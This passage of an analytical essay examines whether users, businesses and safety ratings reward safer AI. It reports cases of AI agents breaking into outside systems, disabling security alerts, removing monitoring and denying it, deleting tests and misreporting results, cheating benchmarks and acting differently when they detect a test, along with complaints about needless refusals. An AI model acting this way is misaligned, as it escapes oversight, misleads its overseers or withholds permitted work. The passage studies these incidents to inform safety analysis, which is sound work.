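If users do reward safer models, a safer company could prosper without making the world safer. Suppose that model B, which is half as dangerous per user as model A, attracts two million people who have never used a chatbot, while all ten million of A's subscribers stay. B's maker earns money that it can spend on safety. But if each model's risk is proportional to its number of users, A's customers still create a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and B's new customers raise the total to 0.22%. B's success reduces the danger only if B draws customers away from A, or if A's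 maker copies B's safety work to avoid losing them.

### What the boycotters were choosing

The boycott was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are forms of misuse rather than misalignment. A boycotter might have had no opinion about whether ChatGPT or Claude was more likely to escape human control.

The decision was also much simpler than choosing a model by its risk. Users only had to know which company had refused the Pentagon and which had agreed, and this was in the headlines. They did not have to compare two small probabilities or trust a developer's description of its own safety work. Dario Amodei's statement that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" also gave them a moral position to support.

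Switching was free, which matters most for judging whether users would pay a premium for safety. Both companies offered a free version, and Anthropic had just released a feature that let people import their saved memories from another assistant. Many people already used more than one assistant, and four in five of the users Zou surveyed a few months later had tried a second. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in March gave up some convenience at most, and got a product that many programmers preferred anyway.

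The boycott shows that many people will choose an AI company on ethical grounds when it costs them nothing. A safer model could benefit from this if it were as cheap and capable as its rivals. We don't know how many of the boycotters would have switched if Claude had cost $8.33 a month more.

### When models broke into real systems

Between July and October 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

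Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins. CNN reported on Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported on Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its investigation of a Claude model that had submitted malicious code to a real software project in July.

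Customers' reactions to these incidents would be better evidence than the boycott, because the incidents involved misalignment and the companies confirmed what happened. But no published data isolate the incidents' effect on usage or subscriptions.

The available figures either end too early or reflect too many influences to show how users responded to the disclosures. Visits to Claude's website fell by 2% in August, the month after Anthropic's first disclosure, but Rijo reports that they had already stopped growing in May. Similarweb's data end in August, before most of the disclosures. AppMagic's estimates end in July, when Claude's downloads fell by 3.5% from the month before and its mobile revenue rose by 8.8%. Neither change could be a response to the incidents, because Anthropic announced the first of them on 30 July.

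Anthropic's accounts cover the right months but don't separate ordinary users from companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter and expected it to pick up in the fourth, which would be odd if customers had lost faith in the product. According to the research company Sacra, about 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September came from some 11,900 large customers. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, so total revenue might barely have changed even if many of them had left.

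Other events that autumn make any change harder to interpret. In September Anthropic stopped offering Claude to minors, which would have reduced its user numbers regardless of any worry about break-ins. Customers were also complaining about usage limits on the paid plans.

Meta's experience suggests that news of a break-in by one of its models did not scare many people away. Its new Muse app reached 10 million downloads in the United States within 40 days, which only 11 apps had done before (Mendes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*). The article appeared in October, two months after CNN reported the break-in. But Muse might have grown faster without CNN's story, and many people who downloaded it may never have heard of the break-in.

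A better test would track each assistant's users monthly from June to December, and compare companies that had disclosed a break-in with those that had not. Even then, a small response would be hard to detect. Claude's monthly visits varied by about 2% between May and August, so the loss of one user in a hundred in protest would have looked like normal variation.

Worried users also had few obvious alternatives. Three large developers had admitted to break-ins within about six weeks, and a developer that had admitted to none might have looked less carefully or kept quiet. In February, by contrast, users could tell from the headlines which company to leave and which to join.

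### Users who want less caution

Anecdotal evidence suggests that some users resist cautious models. The blog The AI Downside collects complaints from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In its article *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026), the most prominent complaint of the week was that Claude refused reasonable requests. The free version would not draw Sonic the Hedgehog because he is a copyrighted character, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all did. The article took its title from a sarcastic post by another user, who could not get Claude to transcribe a handwritten sheet of punk lyrics.

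The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) covers a week in August when programmers described cancelling their Claude subscriptions and moving to rivals such as OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese model DeepSeek. They complained mainly about price, usage limits and unannounced changes of model. One was angry that a model had used up a paid allowance on refusals and lectures. The blog sums up the week's complaints as being about "defection, not doom", even though Anthropic had disclosed its first break-ins only three weeks earlier.

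In September, after Anthropic restricted Claude to adults, several users said they would cancel rather than prove their identity, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026). These forum posts are only stated preferences, and a blog about the downsides of AI will pick out unhappy customers. The posts show that caution annoys some people, but we can't tell from them how many.

None of these precautions had much to do with catastrophic misalignment. One commenter explained that a copyright filter, not a moral judgment by the model, had blocked a book of poems already out of copyright. Age checks are meant to protect children. But customers may not distinguish between kinds of caution, and someone who knows "responsible AI" mainly from being refused a drawing of a cartoon hedgehog has little reason to pay extra for more caution.

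Even a short delay caused by a refusal can outweigh what a safer model is worth to its user. If Claude wrongly refuses one request a month, and the user spends ten minutes finding another way to do the job, a user who values an hour at $20 loses $40 a year. That is far more than the cent or less that a selfish user gains from a safer model, and more than the $8 that a slightly altruistic user, in a market of ten million subscribers, would pay to help cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

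Privacy could conflict with safety too. Developers may need people to read some conversations to catch a model misbehaving, and human review was the feature Zou's respondents would pay most to avoid. A company that monitored its models more closely might have to charge those customers less.

Despite such annoyances, Claude had attracted and kept customers by the summer of 2026. In Zou's survey, 34% of its users had a paid plan, compared with 32% for ChatGPT and 18% for Gemini. About a third of Claude's paid plans came from an employer or school, which had its own reasons for choosing Claude.

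## Do companies buy safety differently?

Companies could make up for individual subscribers' indifference because they spend far more on AI. Large business customers provided about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. A few of the largest have a selfish reason to pay for safety. If the risk differs by 0.1 percentage points, as it does between models A and B, a firm worth $1 trillion that accounts for 1% of the market could justify spending up to $10 million extra on the safer model.

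### Companies and rare disasters

A company is better equipped than a homeowner to deal with an unlikely danger. It can employ a risk officer to think about disasters full time, and its lawyers look for liabilities in its contracts. Its insurers may inspect its precautions before they set a price. It also has much more to lose, so learning the odds is more likely to be worth the time.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, shifting responsibility for catastrophic risks from individuals to firms so that more effort would go into addressing them.

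Hanson relied on research that compared American companies' demand for terrorism cover with their demand for ordinary property cover (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2009, *Corporate Demand for Insurance*). In the figures he quotes, apparently from an earlier version of the study, a 10% price rise cut companies' purchases of terrorism cover by 2.42% and of property cover by 2.91%. Homeowners, by contrast, are quicker to give up hurricane cover than fire cover when prices rise.

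Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also found that larger companies were more likely to have some catastrophe cover. A dollar of terrorism cover cost twice as much in the New York area as in the rest of the country, yet companies there were only half as sensitive to its price. Companies in more danger paid more for protection, as they would in a market that prices in a risk.

But the gap between 2.42% and 2.91% is small, and homeowners can be just as insensitive to price. By Wagner's estimates, the same price rise would deter about 2.5% of flood insurance buyers, yet four in ten homeowners in the riskiest zones have no policy, so buyers who barely react to price may still buy too little protection. The New York companies had also lived through the 2001 attacks, and may have been reacting to that experience, as homeowners do after a flood.

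Other evidence suggests managers make many of the same mistakes as homeowners. *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, argues that many businesses set their budgets from experience instead of analysis, according to a summary in CFO, a magazine for finance executives. An owner may decide the firm has $5,000 to spend on insurance without asking how much protection it needs. Managers also put off precautions whenever they can.

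Insurance companies can also neglect unlikely events, even though pricing them is their business. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, insurers still failed to account for terrorism in the policies they sold to businesses. Risk experts in the near-miss experiments made the same error as the public, so hiring a risk officer may not solve the problem.

Managers might do better because, as a commenter on Hanson's post notes, people lose their jobs over big losses and not over small ones. That could make a manager careful about a fire at the company's only factory. Fear of being fired is less likely to work for a catastrophe that strikes every company at once, because a manager who bought the same AI model as everyone else has a good excuse, and the worst catastrophes would leave no board to fire anyone.

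Terrorism insurance also pays the company that buys it. Kunreuther and Heal's example of small chemical firms is closer to the problem with AI, because an accident at a chemical plant can harm its neighbours. If the firms expect few inspections and low fines, they have little financial reason to follow safety rules.

### A model of who pays for safer AI

Even a company that never thinks about catastrophes may want a safer model because accidents cost it money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety this motive would produce. In Tsoy's model, one AI developer sells access to its AI to several companies that compete with each other.

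Tsoy gives the example of a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's doesn't, because it is hard to tell how much of the fault lies with the provider's original model and how much with the agency's setup.

The companies make their decisions in this order:

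1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead to what the others will do later, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

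cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on and k is the amount the agency adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model would be a, while b measures the extra cost of accidents that training can prevent. β sets how quickly more data reduces those accidents. ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

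In the final step, an agency with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. In the third step, each agency therefore adds safety data until the next dollar spent on it would bring in less than a dollar of profit. If it adds any, it stops when

k + n^ρ = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)),

where λ is the cost of data and A is how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise. The right-hand side does not depend on what the provider has done. If the provider does more of the work, the agency does less, and the total stays the same until the provider has done all of it.

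Each agency invests more in safety training than is best for the agencies as a group, because some of its gain is business taken from the others. With five agencies, β equal to 1, and services halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, each agency aims for about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. With eight or more such agencies, each aims for more than would be best even for the companies and their customers together, although that comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

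The provider tends to invest too little because it has to spend the money before anyone has agreed on a fee, and the agencies then bargain for a share of the benefit. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider receives half of what its safety work is worth to them. When ρ is 0.5 and the agencies are still adding training of their own, the provider does only a quarter of the work that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all gain by paying it to do more, but they don't because each one bargains separately.

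Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. Charging by the amount of text processed, as many developers do, makes a provider invest less in safety than it would if it charged a subscription.

For everyday accidents, the provider's shortfall mostly wastes money, since the agencies make up the difference themselves at greater expense. Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risk out of the model, which covers failures such as offensive language and unqualified advice. These failures cost the client money, and more training data reduces them at a fairly predictable rate.

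With a catastrophic risk, the incentives in Tsoy's model mostly disappear. An agency gains from preventing ordinary accidents partly because its rivals still have them, but a catastrophe would hit all the agencies, so reducing the risk wouldn't win any of them customers. Each agency would also bear only a tiny part of the loss. If the formula still applied with β at 1, an agency that bore one ten-thousandth of the loss would aim for one-hundredth of the safety training it would if it bore all of it.

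The agencies also couldn't easily make up for a careless provider. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation policy, but it probably can't find and remove an unintended aim in a model that another company trained. The provider is in the best position to do that work, but in Tsoy's model it has too little reason to invest.

### How sensitive are companies to price?

An AI developer can charge extra for safety only if its customers don't leave when the price rises. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers and companies access to hundreds of AI models. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word.

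*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and compared each model's price with its use. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cost about five times as much per token as DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, but customers used it about twice as much. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, concluded that many customers will pay more for quality and reliability.

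The comparison doesn't show that a safety premium would be easy to collect. More expensive models also tend to be better, so we can't tell from it how customers would react if one model's price changed. Suppose that doubling a model's price halves its use, and that one model costs twice as much as another but is good enough to get twice as much use at any given price. Customers would then use both models equally, and a graph of price against use would be flat even though price affects use.

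Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a way to hold quality constant. They studied open models, which anyone can download and run, so that several companies (hosts) often sell access to the same model at different prices. Economists describe how strongly buyers react with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The estimates were very different once the researchers compared like with like:

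| Comparison | Extra use when the price is 1% lower |
|---|---|
| All types of model, ignoring quality (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05–0.07% |
| Open models, ignoring quality (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.55% |
| The same open model from different hosts | 1.08% |
| The same, also allowing for lasting differences between hosts | 1.11% |

Whether charging for safety would raise or lower a developer's revenue depends on which estimate is right. Fully pricing in the difference between models A and B would raise the price of a $20 subscription to $28.33, an increase of 42%. If customers saw no benefit in the safer model and the last estimate held for such a large increase, the developer would lose about 32% of its business and 4% of its revenue. With the OpenRouter study's estimate, it would lose only about 2% of its business, and its revenue would rise by almost 39%.

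The last estimate is probably too pessimistic for a company like Anthropic, because switching hosts for the same model is much easier than switching models. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for some customers, partly by price, so some of the apparent price sensitivity may come from the software rather than the customers. The figure for a safer model from a well-known developer probably lies between the two extremes, but no one has measured it.

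Companies pay large premiums for some models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, accounted for about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models may be better in ways that standard tests miss, or that customers may worry about an open model's reputation, privacy or technical support.

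An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), describes a similar puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a programming test (60.4% against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that programmers may have liked qualities the test didn't measure, or that Claude worked better with their tools. The paper left open how customers respond to price, and Fradkin later worked with Demirer on the estimates in the table.

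Customers also tend to stay with a developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's users came largely from the previous Claude model, and Fradkin saw no obvious fall in the use of rival models. MIT FutureTech's workshop report, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, reports that new models rarely take much demand from other developers.

Customer loyalty would help a developer charge its existing customers for safety, but would make it hard to win customers from a riskier rival.

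Companies also don't always pay more when the stakes are higher. In late 2025, people using OpenRouter for legal work paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, while people trying to improve their websites' search rankings paid $1.40. Finance and health users did pay more than most, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Low spending isn't necessarily careless, since a lawyer may need only a cheap model to summarise a document. But these prices follow the difficulty of the task more than the harm a mistake could do.

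OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. The platform handles only about 2% of the world's AI use (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*), and its average account uses more than five models. Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of firms on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one model. Such firms might be slower to leave a developer that raised its prices.

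Budgets have become a bigger concern since then. AI agents use a lot of tokens because they carry out tasks in many steps, and Borri and colleagues link part of the fall in cost per token to companies sending this work to cheaper models. None of these studies measured whether customers would pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. They show that companies will pay for something beyond test scores, which might include safety but is more likely to be quality and convenience.

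### What companies ask for before they buy

The questions companies ask suppliers are a more direct sign of what they want, but there is little public evidence because most contracts are private. One of the few accounts is 张 (2026), *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (roughly, "AI keeps getting smarter, but its makers now have to pay for safety"), an October report for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

According to 张, companies became more demanding once they began connecting AI to their own systems, where a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. They want limits on what the model can reach, a record of what it does, and proof that it can't switch off its own controls. An employee of a Chinese AI developer told 张 that clients now test whether a model can carry out real tasks in a stable and controllable way, and that they often delay a contract, ask for another evaluation or choose a different supplier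 over safety concerns.

These demands mainly protect the buyer, but some also help other people:

| What companies ask for | What the buyer gets | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the data and tools the model can use | Its secrets and main systems are safer | The company's AI can do less harm to them |
| A record of every action, and human approval for risky ones | It can catch expensive mistakes early | Some protection, if staff treat harm to outsiders as a risk |
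| Controls the model can't switch off | It can always stop its own AI | Real protection wherever that company uses the model |
| Contract terms on liability and interruptions | It knows who will pay and when it could lose access | Very little |

An incident that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October shows how the first two demands could help outsiders. Claude had submitted visa applications to the US State Department and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police without being instructed to. A company that required human approval before its AI contacted a government office would prevent this, even if it cared only about avoiding embarrassment.

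Liability terms in contracts do less for safety than they seem to. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from clients to the provider raises the provider's fee to cover its new costs but changes nothing else. Adding liability can make both sides invest more in safety, but a client and its provider have no reason to agree to that, since it would mostly benefit other people.

Buyers' interests can even conflict with those of outsiders. Anthropic's contracts let it cut off a customer without compensation when it reasonably suspects a security threat. Cutting off service could protect the public from a dangerous AI agent. But a company that depends on Claude would prefer a promise of uninterrupted service, and a large enough customer might get one.

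Demand for privacy is easier to understand, because customers are protecting their own secrets. In September 2026, users found that ZCode, a programming tool from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had been packaging their files and sending them to the cloud. Zhipu apologised, and its shares fell by more than 16% over three trading days, though changes to its financing plans and a wider fall in AI shares also contributed.

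Safety may help a developer win a contract, but 张 found no public evidence that it lets developers charge more or keep customers longer. Some people in the Chinese industry say it supports higher prices, but they have published no figures. A customer's minimum standard can still improve safety, because a developer that fails to meet it loses the sale. But developers have no reason to exceed the standard if no one pays extra, and customers set it according to their own risks.

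### Does reliability bring catastrophic safety with it?

Companies pay for reliability, so they might get protection against catastrophic misalignment at no extra cost. Anthropic's leaders argue that safety and commercial appeal go together, and the case is strongest for AI agents. A company wants an agent that stays within its permissions, reports honestly what it has done and stops when told to. An agent that did all three in every situation would be very unlikely to escape human control.

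Recent incidents support this argument. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. In another case, an agent removed a monitoring system and denied it when an employee asked. No company would want an agent that does this, and an AI system would have to do something similar to escape control. Customers who insist on reliable alerts and monitoring are therefore paying for protection against both agents that disable safeguards and AI systems that escape control.

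Everyday use can also give developers early warnings. Thousands of companies run agents on all kinds of tasks and complain when something goes wrong. A customer's complaint that an agent deleted its files may be the developer's first sign of a dangerous tendency, long before a model could do serious damage. Customers don't have to care about strangers or understand small probabilities for this to work.

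The best reply is that companies pay only to prevent their own losses. When Tsoy extends the model to several kinds of safety, companies decide separately how much to invest in each kind, based on how much its failures cost them. They don't invest in preventing failures that cost them nothing. Safety against catastrophes would then improve only if it depended on the same work as everyday reliability.

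How much reliability work reduces catastrophic risk is unknown. Suppose it removes 80% of the faults that cause everyday failures. If those faults also account for half of model A's 0.2% yearly risk, the risk falls to 0.12%, most of the way to model B's 0.1%. If they account for only a tenth, it falls to 0.184%.

Better reliability could also increase the danger by encouraging companies to use AI more. Tsoy notes a version of this effect, in which safety work lowers a company's costs, so it sells more and has more opportunities for accidents. Trust could have a larger effect than cost. If an agent fails half as often but a company gives it three times as many tasks, failures rise by 50%. The company may also give a trusted agent access to more important systems and check its work less often, which would make each failure worse.

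Customers have little influence over what happens inside the developer, either. The OpenAI agents that interfered with alarms and monitoring were working for OpenAI itself. A customer can demand strict controls on the agent it rents, but those controls don't apply to a more capable model that the developer is still training or using for its own research. OpenAI also disclosed in September that agents had got around their restrictions and reached outside systems during training, before customers could choose whether to buy the product.

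Demand for reliability therefore probably reduces the danger from agents that work for customers, because the permissions, alarms and off switches that companies want would also restrain a misaligned system. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm, because companies would consider that model reliable and have no reason to pay for a different one.

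## Can buyers tell which model is safer?

Anyone who uses a chatbot every day soon learns whether it is quick and whether its answers are right, but could use it for years without learning whether it carries a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe. Economists call such a product a credence good, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example, because the driver knows that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part.

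### How careful sellers disappear

George Akerlof described the danger in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are bad, and only the sellers know which. A buyer would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a bad one, so the buyer offers the average, $7,000, for a car of unknown quality. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 won't sell at that price. The good cars leave the market, buyers realise this, and the price falls to $4,000. The good cars go unsold even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

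Something similar can happen to safer AI models. Suppose ten developers have ten million subscribers each. Safety work like that of model B's maker would cost each developer $300 million a year, or $30 per subscriber. To give the market its best chance, assume that every buyer would pay the full $100 a year extra for a model they knew was safer. Buyers know how many developers do the work, but not which ones. If five of the ten do it, buyers will pay an extra $50 for any model.

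| Developers doing the safety work | Extra that buyers pay for any model | What a careful developer keeps after costs | What it would keep if it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $70 | $90 |
| 5 | $50 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $30 | $0 | $20 |
| 1 | $10 | –$20 | $0 |

A developer that stops being careful lowers the price by $10 but saves $30, so it gains $20 per subscriber no matter how many of the others are careful. All the developers therefore stop, and nobody gets the safer model, even though every buyer would have paid $100 for the added safety, which costs $30 to provide.

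Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can keep such a market working. A car dealer's warranty works because a bad car soon breaks down and the dealer has to pay. But an AI developer's warranty against catastrophe would be nearly worthless, because a company bankrupted by the catastrophe couldn't honour it. A brand earns its reputation from customers' experience, and using a model tells customers almost nothing about its risk of causing a catastrophe.

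### What a clean record proves

Suppose a buyer thinks a model is equally likely to be as risky as A (0.2% a year) or as B (0.1%). Every year without a catastrophe makes the lower figure a little more likely:

odds that the model is like B = (0.999 ÷ 0.998)^years.

A clean century raises the probability that the model is like B only from 50% to 52.5%. The buyer would need about 2,900 clean years to be 95% sure.

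Heavy use doesn't speed this up. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so a crash risk of one in a million per flight soon shows up in the statistics. But a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe already covers all of a model's conversations that year, so a billion harmless conversations count as only one year without a catastrophe. Developers also replace their models every few months, so no model lasts long enough to build up its own record.

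Common faults are much easier to measure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented how well it had done, and in about 2% it evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. A few thousand sessions are enough to compare models on faults like these. Anyone who wants to rate models for catastrophic risk has to hope that the common faults help predict the rare ones.

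### Testing how often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the newest guide for buyers, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports results from 17 benchmarks (standard tests), some on misuse and some on how agents behave while working for users. The benchmark closest to misalignment measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly.

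In the test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

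Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones may be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error that ranged from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that never cheated in 125 runs (25 scenarios, five times each) could still have a true cheating rate as high as 2.4%.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is building 12 more benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, though the partnership doesn't appear to have made it lenient toward Nvidia. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists Nvidia's open model among the models that cheated most. The model also came last in a test of prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that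 the agent reads.

Cheating may be a warning sign. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers.

The rates are still a poor guide to which model is more likely to cause a catastrophe, because causing one also requires ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, while Astra is one of the most capable on sale. A model that rarely misbehaves may still be more dangerous if it is capable of taking over a power grid.

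Rankings also depend on the test. Google's newest Gemini models were middling on cheating but among the best at resisting prompt injection. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's cheating test, but peralice (2026) ran an unfinished benchmark, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, on which Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. A buyer might pay a lot extra for Fable after seeing only the second result, but would pay nothing extra after seeing only the first.

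The UK government's AI Security Institute uses yet another definition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. The institute treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor misses some cases. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, less than half of the answers described it as wrong.

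### Grading the companies

A buyer could instead ask which company is more careful. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine developers on 37 indicators, from whistleblower rules to models' scores on safety benchmarks. In the latest edition, published in July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it has no commercial reason to favour a developer. But its own views affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company filled in the institute's survey, which four of the nine didn't.

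The index's existential safety section is the most relevant to catastrophe. It grades each company's plans and research for keeping very powerful systems under control. The highest grade was a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies got an F. Buyers can learn from these grades that the experts don't trust any company's plans, but they get little help choosing a product.

Reviewers relied mostly on what companies publish, and the institute admits that it can't easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before any of that summer's break-ins came to light. And as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions, the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Setting the grades beside Gray Swan's results shows how much one company's models can differ:

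| Company | Grade in the AI Safety Index | Share of Gray Swan's test runs in which its models cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

### The developers' own reports

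The most detailed information comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about the testing of a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November card chapter by chapter. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, the behaviour of agents, resistance to prompt injection and the risk of misalignment, and includes findings from METR, an outside evaluator, on the model's capabilities.

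A developer can look inside its own model and test it for months before release, which no outsider can match. But it also pays for the tests, chooses most of them and reports the results, and it has a product to sell. Because each developer picks its own tests, the reports on two rival models are hard to compare. A subscriber who values the safer model at $8 a year won't read either report. Large companies can employ someone to try to compare them, and some already ask suppliers for extra evaluations.

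### Models that recognise a test

All of these sources depend on models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere, and some don't. In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds, a test that is obviously a test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating rate about fivefold.

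Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity for signs that the model is treating a situation as a test and acting on that. It found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The system card gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains.

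A model's safety rating may be too high or too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose made them worse. So a rating may be too low for a model that guesses the purpose wrong and too high for one that guesses it right, and more capable models will probably guess right more often.

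### What labels did in other markets

Labels can change what people buy even when buyers can't check quality themselves. In 1998, for example, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. The requirement to display the grade took effect at different times in different cities, so *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) could compare restaurants that had to show their grade with others that didn't yet. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C.

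Ten million subscribers at $20 a month bring in $2.4 billion a year. If a good safety grade made the same 6.7-percentage-point difference to revenue for model B's maker, the company would earn about $160 million more a year, a little over half of what its safety work costs.

Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, a finding that advocates of disclosure often cited but that later work overturned. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that an enormous salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grading began, and that illness then fell by about as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't introduced grading. Customers therefore seem able to reward good grades even when grading doesn't make anyone safer.

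Diners who pick a clean restaurant protect themselves from food poisoning. Studies of security labels on internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart televisions, also mostly concern the buyer's own losses. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson and colleagues (2020) had about 3,000 people choose between imaginary devices. People preferred devices with a label, unless it implied weak security, and would pay at least as much for security as for better features. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) used real incentives. Their 180 participants also paid significantly more for better protection, most of all for removing identifying information from their stored data.

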